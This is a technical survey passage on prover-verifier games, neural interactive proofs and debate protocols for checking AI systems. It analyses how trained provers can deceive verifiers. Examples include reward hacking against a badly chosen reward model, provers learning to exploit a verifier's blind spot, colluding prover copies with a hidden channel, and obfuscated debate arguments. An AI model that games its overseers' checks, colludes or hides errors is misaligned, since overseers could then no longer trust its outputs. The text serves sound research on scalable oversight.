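The assumption of a perfect rule limits the original theorem considerably. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that if a proof system never accepts a false claim, the problem must be in NP, so its "yes" answers have certificates that are quick to check. The theorem does not cover the coin-tossing protocol for remainders, because that protocol has a small chance of accepting a false claim. They also give a counterexample showing that equilibria can fail to match valid protocols once a valid protocol may accept some false claims.

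### When neither player leads

If both players choose at the same time, a good protocol is still an equilibrium. The prover can't get more "yes" answers against the perfect rule, and the verifier can't improve on a loss of zero.

But the game also has an equilibrium in which nobody communicates. Suppose the prover writes "bug" about every program and the verifier always answers 50%. The verifier gains nothing by reading the message, because it is always the same, and the prover gains nothing by sending a failing list, because the verifier would still answer 50%. Both have a loss of 0.69, and neither can lower it by switching to the good protocol alone. Anil and colleagues call this the coordination problem.

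Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this kind of failure does not occur when the sender commits to a strategy, because that choice establishes what each message means. A prover that commits first with a logarithmic loss can also decide what its messages mean, but it chooses to make them meaningless.

The silent equilibrium is fragile. If the prover sends even one failing list in a thousand messages, the verifier can lower its loss by accepting failing lists, and the prover then does better by sending more of them. Anil and colleagues use this in training by first training the prover to solve the problem itself, so that its early messages probably contain some information about the answer. They also found that updating the verifier several times for each prover update helped stop it from ignoring the prover early on.

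### The binary erasure channel

The binary erasure channel is simple enough that we can follow the whole course of training. The prover sees a bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and gains when the verifier answers 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can send one message only when the bit is 1 and another only when the bit is 0, so each of these certifies the bit. The other messages are blanks, which it can send in either case.

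Let a be the probability that the prover sends the certificate when the bit is 1, and let b be the probability that it sends the other certificate when the bit is 0. Let q₁, q₀ and q₂ be the verifier's probability of answering 1 after a certificate for 1, a certificate for 0 and a blank. The prover's loss, added up over the two possible bits, is:

L = −a log q₁ − b log q₀ − (2 − a − b) log q₂

The verifier's best response is to set q₁ close to 1, q₀ close to 0, and q₂ close to (1 − a)/(2 − a − b), which is the share of blanks that come from a 1. (Anil and colleagues smooth the labels slightly so that no probability reaches exactly 0 or 1.)

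In the simultaneous game, the prover treats the verifier's current probabilities as fixed. The slopes of its loss are then:

∂L/∂a = log q₂ − log q₁, which is negative

∂L/∂b = log q₂ − log q₀, which is positive

Gradient descent moves against the slope, so a rises and b falls. Both changes lower q₂, because a growing share of the blanks come from zeros. As blanks become less convincing, the prover gains more from sending the certificate for 1, so a keeps rising until it reaches 1. The verifier then answers 1 only when it receives that certificate. At that point a blank is as bad for the prover as a certificate for 0, so b stops changing.

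A prover that leads also takes into account how the verifier will respond. Sending the certificate more often lowers q₂, and that makes every blank more costly. Without smoothing, this adds u = (1 − b)/(1 − a) to the slope for a, which becomes:

dL/da = u − log(1 + u)

This is positive for every u above zero, so a now falls. For instance, if a and b both start at ½, the slope for a is −0.69 when the prover ignores the verifier's response. Including the response adds 1, which makes the slope +0.31. The slope for b is also positive, so a and b both fall to zero, and the prover eventually sends only blanks.

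The convergence proof for simultaneous play assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover and that every message has nonzero probability at the start, which rules out starting at the silent equilibrium. When the verifier leads, Anil and colleagues report only local convergence, meaning that training reaches the equilibrium if it starts close enough. Their appendix doesn't include a proof of this.

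The problem also leaves out the hardest parts of verification, because its rules make certificates impossible to forge and the verifier never has to learn to check one. The result is evidence that gradient descent can escape uninformative communication, but not that a network will learn to tell a real proof from a fake.

### Training a verifier to go first

For neural networks, "the verifier goes first" describes a training loop inside another loop:

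1. Hold the verifier's weights fixed.
2. Train the prover until its reward against this verifier stops rising.
3. Measure the verifier's loss on the messages that the trained prover sends.
4. Change the verifier's weights in a way that would lower this loss after the prover has retrained, then start again.

Garrido-Merchán stresses that updating both networks at the same rate is a different game with a different solution, so the update schedule is a modeling choice, not an implementation detail. Fixing the verifier's weights makes its commitment credible. The prover must also be able to observe that commitment, which it does through its rewards.

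The last step requires foresight. If θ_v and θ_p are the weights of the verifier and the prover, the gradient for a leading verifier is:

dL_v/dθ_v = ∇_v L_v + (dθ_p/dθ_v)ᵀ ∇_p L_v

The term ∇_v L_v is the direct effect of changing the verifier while the prover's messages stay the same. The rest of the gradient is the effect of the new messages that the prover will learn to send. Suppose the current prover never sends a false list, and the verifier is changed to check lists less carefully. The direct effect is zero, because there are no false lists to miss. The full gradient includes the increase in the verifier's loss that would follow when the prover learned to send false lists.

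This calculation takes a lot of compute. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a method that updates the prover much faster than the verifier and corrects the verifier's gradient for the prover's response. Earlier work showed that, with high probability, such updates converge locally to a verifier-leading equilibrium. The correction requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the prover, which is impractical for a large network. An approximation called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) takes less compute because it replaces the inverse with a learning rate, but it may fail to converge. Hammond and Adam-Day didn't use these methods in their experiments.

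In each round, Kirchner and colleagues train the verifier on a balanced mixture of solutions from earlier provers, then train the prover against the new verifier. The verifier moves first within the round, but it learns from what past provers did and cannot calculate what the next one will do. They say they have no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, and aim for an approximate local one.

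A verifier that stays fixed throughout training moves first, but this gives it little protection unless whoever chose it anticipated the prover's response. Garrido-Merchán describes ordinary training from human feedback as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer commits to a reward model, a network that scores responses, and the language model then learns whatever earns the highest score. Reward hacking is the language model's best response to a badly chosen reward model.

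The speed of updates can also reverse the order. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies decision-makers whose subjects adapt to their rules, and shows that the player who updates more slowly becomes the leader. In one example, a spam filter retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week. The filter adapts to a new email long before the week is over, so the spammers do best to write emails that will still work after the filter has responded. A verifier that retrains very quickly could likewise make the prover the leader.

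This seems to conflict with the proof for the binary erasure channel, where a fast verifier leads to the good protocol. The results differ because each prover update in that proof uses the verifier's current probabilities and ignores how they will change, while the spammers count a whole week of clicks, which includes the filter's reaction. A developer who trains several provers and keeps the one that scores best against a retrained verifier is also counting the verifier's reaction, and may select the prover that reveals least.

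Anil and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium and then test it, which takes less computation than calculating responses. This is a reasonable approach because every verifier-leading equilibrium in their model is also a Nash equilibrium. After training, they freeze the verifier and continue to train the prover against it. They also optimize individual messages directly, which corresponds to a prover that chooses after seeing the instance. If the verifier accepts no false claims under either attack, it has passed a test that a leading verifier should pass. They acknowledge that it might still accept false proofs that are hard to find.

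In some games, the verifier shouldn't lead. In the logistic regression problems that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, both sides do better when the people being classified lead. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also puts its prover, Alice, first. An Alice who always answers correctly beats any opponent, however much computing power the opponent has, so she can safely commit. Her opponent, Bob, has to follow because the proof constructs his strategy only after Alice's is fixed.

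## Longer exchanges and worst-case guarantees

The theorem about a leading verifier assumes that one of the verifier's rules is perfect. Hammond and Adam-Day drop this assumption in their Proposition 7. In their counterexample, a valid protocol still exists, but each of the verifier's rules can be fooled by some prover, so the verifier has to mix rules.

### A game without a perfect rule

The input is a number from 0 to 3, and the correct answer is "yes" if the number is odd. The prover also sends a number from 0 to 3 as its message, and it has three strategies for choosing that message.

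| Input | Correct answer | Strategy A sends | Strategy B sends | Strategy C sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | no | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | yes | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The verifier can mix three rules, each based only on the message: answer "yes" to messages 1 and 2, answer "yes" to messages 0 and 1, or always answer "yes". The first rule is always correct against strategy A but wrong on input 2 against strategy B.

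Suppose the verifier uses the first rule with probability 5/8 and the second with probability 3/8. It then always accepts a message of 1, so strategy A gets a "yes" for every odd number. None of the three strategies gets a "yes" for an even number more than 5/8 of the time. The two error rates are 0 and 5/8, which add up to less than 1, so strategy A and this mixture form a valid protocol. They are not an equilibrium, though, because the prover gains from every "yes". Switching to strategy B raises its chance on input 2 from 3/8 to 5/8 and changes nothing else. (Soundness here depends on the short list of strategies. A prover that could send 1 for every input would always get a "yes".)

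The proposition also states that an equilibrium need not be valid, but Hammond and Adam-Day's example doesn't establish this. They argue that if input 3 is very common, the verifier will accept almost anything to be right about it. Their proof assumes that strategies A and B never get a "yes" for input 3, but both send 1, which all three rules accept. The prover therefore never does better with C than with B. The verifier's best commitment is an even mixture of the first two rules, which is valid.

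A different game shows that the statement is still correct. The game has a common correct program, a rare correct one and a rare faulty one. Answering "yes" flags the program as having a bug, and the prover can only send the verifier the program's true identity. The verifier can mix three rules: flag everything except the common program, flag everything except the rare correct program, or flag nothing. An even mixture of the first two is valid because it always flags the faulty program and flags each correct one half the time.

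If the common program makes up 90% of the inputs and the other two 5% each, that mixture has an average logarithmic loss of 0.66. An even mixture of the first and third rules has the lowest possible average, 0.07. This verifier is always right about the common program, but it flags each rare one half the time, whether or not the program has a bug. Its error rates add up to 1, so it is not valid. The average loss gives little incentive for accuracy on rare inputs.

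### Several rounds and worst-case losses

Hammond and Adam-Day's replacement, *nip* (neural interactive proof), changes both the exchange and the losses. The prover and verifier take turns, and the verifier decides when to stop. The verifier can therefore ask questions, which the protocol for remainders requires and the one-message game does not allow.

Let ℓ(σ, x) be the probability that the verdict on input x is wrong when the players follow the strategies σ. Let W₁ be the highest value of ℓ among inputs whose true label is "yes", and W₀ the highest among inputs whose true label is "no". The losses are:

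L_p = W₁ − W₀

L_v = W₁ + W₀

W₁ is the verifier's rejection rate on the true claim it rejects most often, and W₀ is its acceptance rate on the false claim it accepts most often from this prover. Both players want W₁ to be low. The prover wants W₀ to be high and the verifier wants it to be low, so the prover is again partly aligned with the verifier. But the losses now depend only on these two claims, however rare they are.

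In the protocol for remainders, W₁ is 0 and W₀ halves with each round. After one round, the verifier's loss is 0.5 and the prover's is −0.5. After ten rounds, the losses are about 0.001 and −0.001. The prover would rather stop after one round, but the verifier decides when to stop.

Some hand-designed protocols achieve very low worst-case error. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) tests language-model agents with six families of randomised checks, each of which accepts a false claim less than once in eight million attempts, whatever the prover does. By contrast, the verifier in *Trust but Verify* (2026) had to use its own judgment, because language models with fixed weights played both roles. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the verifier knew too little to assess the replies, so the gap in accuracy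 between the answers it accepted and those it rejected collapsed.

In theory, the longer exchange can also handle problems beyond NP. Interactive proofs with a small chance of error can handle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Hammond and Adam-Day conclude that nip covers the same class if the prover has unlimited computing power.

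That conclusion applies to tasks that someone can write down as a computation. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out that the classical result does not carry over when the task depends on an outside source of answers, such as human judgment. They cite a proof that no single-prover protocol can handle every task of this kind efficiently. If the outcome depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all. They construct protocols for robust tasks, whose outcome stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change, so the verifier can check just a sample. Asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer can make a task more robust. But many important tasks are not robust, since one bad clause makes a legal contract bad and the 10:00 bug alone makes a program faulty.

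### Why equilibria match valid protocols

Hammond and Adam-Day's Theorem 8 states that if a problem has a valid protocol, its valid protocols are exactly the approximate verifier-leading equilibria of the nip game.

The prover sees the input before it sends anything, so it can treat true and false claims differently. Its best response to a given verifier is to be as helpful as possible about true claims and as misleading as possible about false ones. This gives the lowest W₁ and the highest W₀ possible against that verifier. The verifier's loss is then the sum of its completeness and soundness errors, which must be below 1 for a protocol to be valid. A verifier that leads picks the strategy that minimizes this sum. If any valid protocol exists, the minimum is below 1, so the equilibrium is valid.

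The equilibria have to be approximate because a valid protocol, such as a single round of the remainder protocol, may be far from the best one. Hammond and Adam-Day allow each player's loss to exceed its best possible value by a margin. Let k be the smallest total error of any valid protocol. The prover's margin is 1 − k, and the verifier's margin is set to allow any total error below 1.

For the prover, the argument is by contradiction. Suppose a valid protocol has error rates ε_c and ε_s, and the prover could gain at least 1 − k by switching to a strategy with error rates ε_c′ and ε_s′:

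ε_c′ − ε_s′ + (1 − k) ≤ ε_c − ε_s

Since the protocol is sound, the proof takes ε_s′ to be no larger than ε_s. Adding 2ε_s′ to the left and 2ε_s to the right therefore keeps the inequality true:

ε_c′ + ε_s′ + (1 − k) ≤ ε_c + ε_s

The left side is at least 1, because no total error is smaller than k. The right side is below 1 because the protocol is valid. This is a contradiction, so the prover cannot gain that much.

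This half of the theorem has a gap. The comparison of ε_s′ with ε_s holds only if the original prover is already as good as any other at getting false claims accepted. An honest prover that sends nothing about correct programs doesn't meet this condition, and it might gain more than the margin by starting to cheat. The proof also omits a check of the verifier's margin in this direction. The other half, that approximate equilibria are valid, does not have this problem, and it is the half a developer needs. But the guarantee is weak, because a verifier that accepts the most convincing false claim 90% of the time still passes if k is close to zero.

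### Average accuracy and the worst case

The nip losses don't fit Hammond and Adam-Day's definition of a prover-verifier game. Its first condition requires the verifier's loss to fall exactly when its expected accuracy rises. Suppose one verifier is always right on 99% of inputs and always wrong on the other 1%, all of which are false claims. Another is right 90% of the time on every input. The first has the higher expected accuracy, so under this condition it should have the lower loss, but its nip loss is 1 and the second verifier's is 0.2.

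The two measures agree about a perfect verifier if every input has nonzero probability, but they can disagree about which imperfect verifier is best. This does not affect Theorem 8, because its proof uses only the nip losses. The simplest fix would be to replace expected accuracy in the condition with a worst-case measure.

A trained prover can make the difference very large. Suppose the prover now writes the programs and earns a reward whenever the verifier passes one. The verifier always passes programs whose only flaw is the 10:00 bug, and judges all others correctly. The prover can write correct programs for only half of the specifications. For the rest, it initially produces this bug one time in fifty.

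| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 50% | 50% |
| Programs with other bugs | 49% | 0% |
| Programs with only the 10:00 bug | 1% | 50% |
| Programs the verifier passes | 51% | 100% |
| Verifier's accuracy | 99% | 50% |

The verifier is the same in both columns. Its accuracy drops because the prover learned to write the programs that the verifier misjudges. The verifier's nip loss is 1 before and after training, so a worst-case measure would have revealed the problem at the start.

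Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove a general result of this kind for reward models. If all the outputs of a bad strategy together make up less than 1% of the training data, a reward model can have an average error of at most 1% and still give that strategy the highest reward. In a summary of the work, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that answers dangerous questions, replacing every space with a cat emoji. Such answers are so rare in the data that a reward model could score them highly while barely changing its average error.

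Choosing better training data doesn't always help. If there are at least 100 bad strategies that have no outputs in common, at least one of them must account for at most 1% of the data. A sufficiently accurate reward model would be safe, but the accuracy it needs depends on the rarest possible output, which makes the requirement impractical for large problems. These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model can fit the data, but they don't show that training will produce one.

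A worst-case guarantee also helps a user who has only one answer to check. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student whose model scores 90% on algebra tests and has just answered "42". He can't be certain of this answer from the score, but he could be from a proof that a sound verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues require soundness for every input and every prover, but measure how well the model proves its correct answers only on average. The nip game requires the worst case for both. If the verifier requires a failing list and the prover can never find one for even a single faulty program, W₁ is 1 and the protocol is not valid. Amit and colleagues' requirement is much more realistic for a trained prover.

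### Finding the worst inputs

Nobody can measure worst-case loss directly from a sample. If the verifier fails on one input in a million, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such input. The simplest approach is to train on average loss anyway. Hammond and Adam-Day show that this is enough if two conditions hold: the worst loss in the data is close to the worst loss overall, and the strategy with the best average also does nearly as well as possible on the worst example in the data. The first condition fails in the example above because the sample probably contains none of the inputs on which the verifier fails.

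Their alternative is to add a third player, an adversary that searches for hard inputs. It picks one true claim s and one false claim x, and its reward is the verifier's total error on the two. The other players' losses become:

L_p = ℓ(σ, s) − ℓ(σ, x)

L_v = ℓ(σ, s) + ℓ(σ, x)

If the adversary always finds the hardest pair, these losses equal the original nip losses. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the approximate equilibria are also the same, as long as the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last.

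The adversary must be able to pick any possible input, and someone has to know the true label of each one it picks. For programs, the adversary could insert a bug into a correct program and confirm that the result fails a test. This gives a reliable label but limits the search to bugs the adversary can produce and the tests can catch. A trained adversary, like a verifier, may miss some kinds of input. If it never tries back-to-back bookings, the measured loss will be low while the true worst-case loss stays at 1.

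### Anticipating the prover's learning

The second difficulty is that the theorem requires the verifier to lead, so its updates have to anticipate the prover's response. A small example with one weight per player shows what this changes. Let v be how loosely the verifier checks failing lists, from 0 to 1, and let p be how often the prover sends false ones:

L_p = ½p² − vp

L_v = ½(1 − v)² + p²

The first term of L_v is the loss from strict checks, which reject some genuine but badly formatted lists. The prover's best response is p = v, so looser checks lead to more false lists.

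If the verifier's updates ignore this response, the slope of its loss is −(1 − v). This is negative for every v below 1, so training keeps loosening the checks until v reaches 1. The prover follows, and the verifier ends with a loss of 1. Including the response adds 2p × dp/dv to the slope, where:

dp/dv = −(∂²L_p/∂p²)⁻¹ × ∂²L_p/∂p∂v = 1

Since p = v, the full slope is −(1 − v) + 2v. Training now stops at v = 1/3, where the verifier's loss is also 1/3.

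LOLA, the less compute-intensive approximation for large networks, anticipates only one step of the prover's learning. If the prover's learning rate is 0.1, the verifier in the example settles at v = 0.83 with a loss of 0.71. That is better than ignoring the prover's response but much worse than anticipating all of it. Hammond and Adam-Day note that a blend of LOLA and an earlier method called LookAhead has better convergence guarantees, though only near a stable point. In their conference slides, they describe these worst-case equilibria as challenging to reach and say that training algorithms still need much progress.

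### Two provers with the same reward

A verifier can also question two provers separately. In *mnip*, the two-prover version of nip, the provers have the same loss and can agree beforehand on a plan and a shared source of randomness. Once questioning begins, they cannot communicate, and neither sees what the verifier asks the other.

Suppose the provers claim that a long calculation ends in a particular number, and the verifier can check any single step but not all of them. The verifier asks one prover for two neighbouring lines of the calculation, chosen at random, and checks that the second follows from the first. A single prover could invent a pair that fits together each time, so the verifier asks the other prover for just one of the two lines. That prover doesn't know which pair the first was asked about, so its answers have to come from one fixed version of the calculation. If the result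 is false, this version contains a bad step. When the verifier asks about that step, the first prover must either show the error or change a line, and a changed line may contradict the other prover's answer.

A verifier that checks steps of a long calculation at random is unlikely to find a single bad one. Protocols of this kind therefore encode the calculation so that a single error affects much of what the provers send. If the provers have unlimited computing power, these protocols work for every problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose certificates are far too long for the verifier to read.

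Hammond and Adam-Day extend Theorem 8 to this game. Because the provers share a loss and a plan, the proof treats them as a single player holding two separate conversations. The provers could be two copies of the same model, since the theorem holds even if they think alike and plan a lie together. It does not hold if they have a hidden channel between them, so a developer would have to make sure that neither copy could see the other's conversation.

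## Two provers arguing against each other

The two provers in mnip share a reward, so they may plan a lie together. In a debate, whatever one prover gains, the other loses. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way when their work is too complicated for a person to check directly. Both provers see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge decides who wins.

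Suppose Alice says the booking program has no bug and Bob says it has one. If the program has the 10:00 bug, Bob can send two bookings, 9:00 to 10:00 and 10:00 to 11:00, for which the program returns 2. Alice might reply that 2 is correct because the second meeting needs its own room. The judge now only has to decide whether a meeting can start at 10:00 in a room that becomes free at 10:00, and doesn't have to read any code.

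A single prover that gained only from wrong verdicts had no reason to send this list. In a debate, one of the provers always gains from the correct verdict, whichever verdict that is. Neither prover has to be rewarded for honesty, and Bob would defend the program as hard as he attacks it now if he had Alice's side. Debate also makes a "no bug" verdict more informative, because a lone hostile prover can hide a bug by not mentioning it, but Alice can't stop Bob from pointing it out.

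All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. They hope that where it does hold, both provers will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium.

### Why a weak judge can decide hard problems

A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice says someone should go on vacation to Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They don't list every advantage of both places. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska, and she loses.

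To find out how much a debate can decide in theory, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Below, ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y".

| Who speaks | The answer is "yes" if | Problems covered |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | H(q) | P |
| Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
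| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | one level above NP |
| both, for polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

In the third row, Alice wins if she can make a statement x that survives every reply y, and Bob wins if he has a good reply to every x. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written in the form in the last row. Alice chooses the values after each ∃, Bob chooses those after each ∀, and the judge evaluates H once at the end. Alice has a winning strategy if the formula is true, and Bob has one if it is false.

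For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are really six. The judge asks her to divide the total, and she says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob picks the upper half, which really has two. Alice says this half has one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again picks the upper half. She then claims one prime from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob picks the last pair, Alice says that 15 is prime, and the judge notices that it is 3 × 5. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the judge would check a thousand simple additions and whether one number is prime.

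The judge can read very little of such a debate and still decide correctly. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a problem that can be solved by a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads that gate's name, its output and its two inputs, which come to 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. For every problem that a debate of polynomial length can decide, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

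These results assume that the provers have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. To know which half of Alice's count is wrong, Bob has to count the primes in it, and for numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes around 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. The judge must also be right about the last small claim. If the judge thinks that 15 is prime, Alice wins even if all of Bob's moves were correct.

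### Errors that nobody can find

Provers with limited computing power can have a reason to lie. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tried debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate, which they call an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Both provers know that at least one of these two claims is false, but Bob has to say which. If he could do that reliably, he could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range. He can only guess, and he has almost no chance of guessing right about a thousand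 times in a row, so Alice almost certainly ends up defending a true claim about a tiny range and wins.

Debate can reach the wrong answer even on an easy question, not just leave hard ones unsettled. Both provers know whether this number is prime, and the wrong answer still wins. Training would therefore reward Alice for lying and for getting better at constructing arguments like this.

The judge can't solve the problem by siding with Bob whenever he says there must be an error somewhere, because Bob would then say this about every long argument, including the correct ones. But if the judge trusts long arguments, Alice gains by hiding errors in them. Checking a few steps is unlikely to show the judge whether an argument is correct or obfuscated, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is right too.

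Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried by debates about physics problems, such as one about icebergs, where the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. In their recipe, Alice picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and supports her answer, then repeats the process for the sub-claim. At each step, she has either reached a true claim she can defend honestly or gained another false one to build on, and she doesn't need to know which.

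They conclude that when provers have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what the provers could have fully verified with their own resources. In complexity terms, this reduces debate from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose proofs a fast randomized checker can verify.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept this limit and ask how little human judgment a debate needs within it. In their main protocol, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find an error by checking the steps in order. An honest prover needs little more time than it takes to carry out the argument, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument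 is.

Alice could no longer win with her false claim about RSA-2048, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor, and there are far too many.

People don't always agree, so a second version treats each human judgment as random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them see the flaw. If he doesn't, the debate continues with a randomly drawn answer, which has a 75% chance of being that the study is flawed. Both provers contribute to the random number, so neither can control the draw.

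In this version, the judge needs a number of human judgments proportional to K², where K measures how much small errors add up. If every human judgment shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. In the worst case, K is about as large as T, and the debate takes more judgments than checking every step would. The constant factors are also large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment, so the theorem describes how the number of judgments grows but doesn't give a practical sample size.

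Both versions require an argument short enough to write out, which a person could check in full given enough time. Much of what experts know doesn't come in this form. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many answers they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. The theorems also assume that the provers can predict human judgments accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

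### Making Alice find the error

*Prover-estimator debate* returns to arguments that are too long to write out, but changes who has to find the error. Alice still splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob now estimates how likely each one is to be true, instead of picking one to attack. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

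Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. Neither prover knows which range it is. Bob gives each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice's reward is the size of Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and minus that amount if she gets it wrong. If she picks a range and says that 10% is too high, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the remaining time:

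0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying it is too low also earns her zero on average. She can profit only if she knows something that Bob's probabilities don't reflect, so hiding an error from both of them no longer helps her.

In the full protocol, nobody knows the truth about a sub-claim until the end. Each round therefore compares Bob's probability for a claim with the one implied by his probabilities for its sub-claims, and only the last round uses human judgment. If Bob lies at the start, he eventually has to contradict either himself or the human judge. The stakes grow each round, so when he does, an honest Alice gains more than she has lost so far.

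Bob can still defeat some correct arguments. Suppose Alice's claim is true only if ten sub-claims are all true, and they are. Bob says that exactly one of them is false and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. His probability for each sub-claim is off by only 10 percentage points, but his probability for the whole claim is off by 100. Alice gains very little by disputing any one of the ten.

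*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore requires Alice's arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The argument with ten sub-claims has ρ = 10. This definition comes from a July 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the original theorem. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right, so the protocol is safe but not useful.

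If Alice can answer all the sub-claims and has a stable argument for nearly every question, then in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader, she correctly answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions, where ε is a small error rate. The reward differences that training has to detect shrink as ε gets smaller.

Bob is the weak point. The proof shows that he needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, but the amount he needs includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of sub-claims per step. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion. The proof also constructs his strategy using the true answers, which nobody has, so it shows that a good strategy exists, but training would still have to find it.

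### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same stable problems with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and answers each one. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random for the next round. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining sub-claim.

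In their example, Alice's claim is true if a majority of the published papers on a topic support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and his chance of picking one that doesn't support the claim is at least 17/66, or just over 1/4.

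If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error would reverse the majority. Checking one of those 50 at random would find the error only one time in 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain. The rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive.

The general measure is *fractional block sensitivity*. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of the weights. With 66 supporting papers, reversing the conclusion takes 17 errors, so Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, a single error reverses the conclusion, so each paper needs a weight of 1, and the sum is 50. If the conclusion requires all n sub-claims to be true, the sensitivity is n.

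Let ρ be the highest sensitivity that the rules allow. If Alice's overall claim is false, then the answers she got wrong form a set that reverses the conclusion, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The sum is at most ρ, which gives:

P(Bob picks a false answer) ≥ 1/ρ

Alice now has to defend a false answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. The probability that a false answer survives as the topic of debate through all d rounds, and the human judge then rejects it, is at least:

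(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ⁻ᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, one debate catches a lie at least 1 time in 64. Catching it with 99% probability takes 293 debates. In general, the number of debates is about ρᵈ times a logarithmic factor that depends on how certain the judge wants to be. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, checking everything would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 of them.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better on the same argument if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. The idea is that errors can hide where a checker seldom looks. However the checker spreads its questions, some set of errors reverses the conclusion while receiving at most 1/ρ of the attention at each level, or ρ⁻ᵈ over d levels. With m questions, the checker comes across one of these errors with probability at most m/ρᵈ. To be right with probability 1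 − ε whether or not the errors are there, it needs:

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

In the example with ρ = 4 and three rounds, 90% reliability therefore requires at least 52 questions. The bound applies when every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different. It counts both the questions that go to a person and those that Bob answers himself by predicting human judgment. Doubly-efficient debate needs only a constant number of human judgments, but this does not contradict the bound, because Bob goes through every step himself in that protocol.

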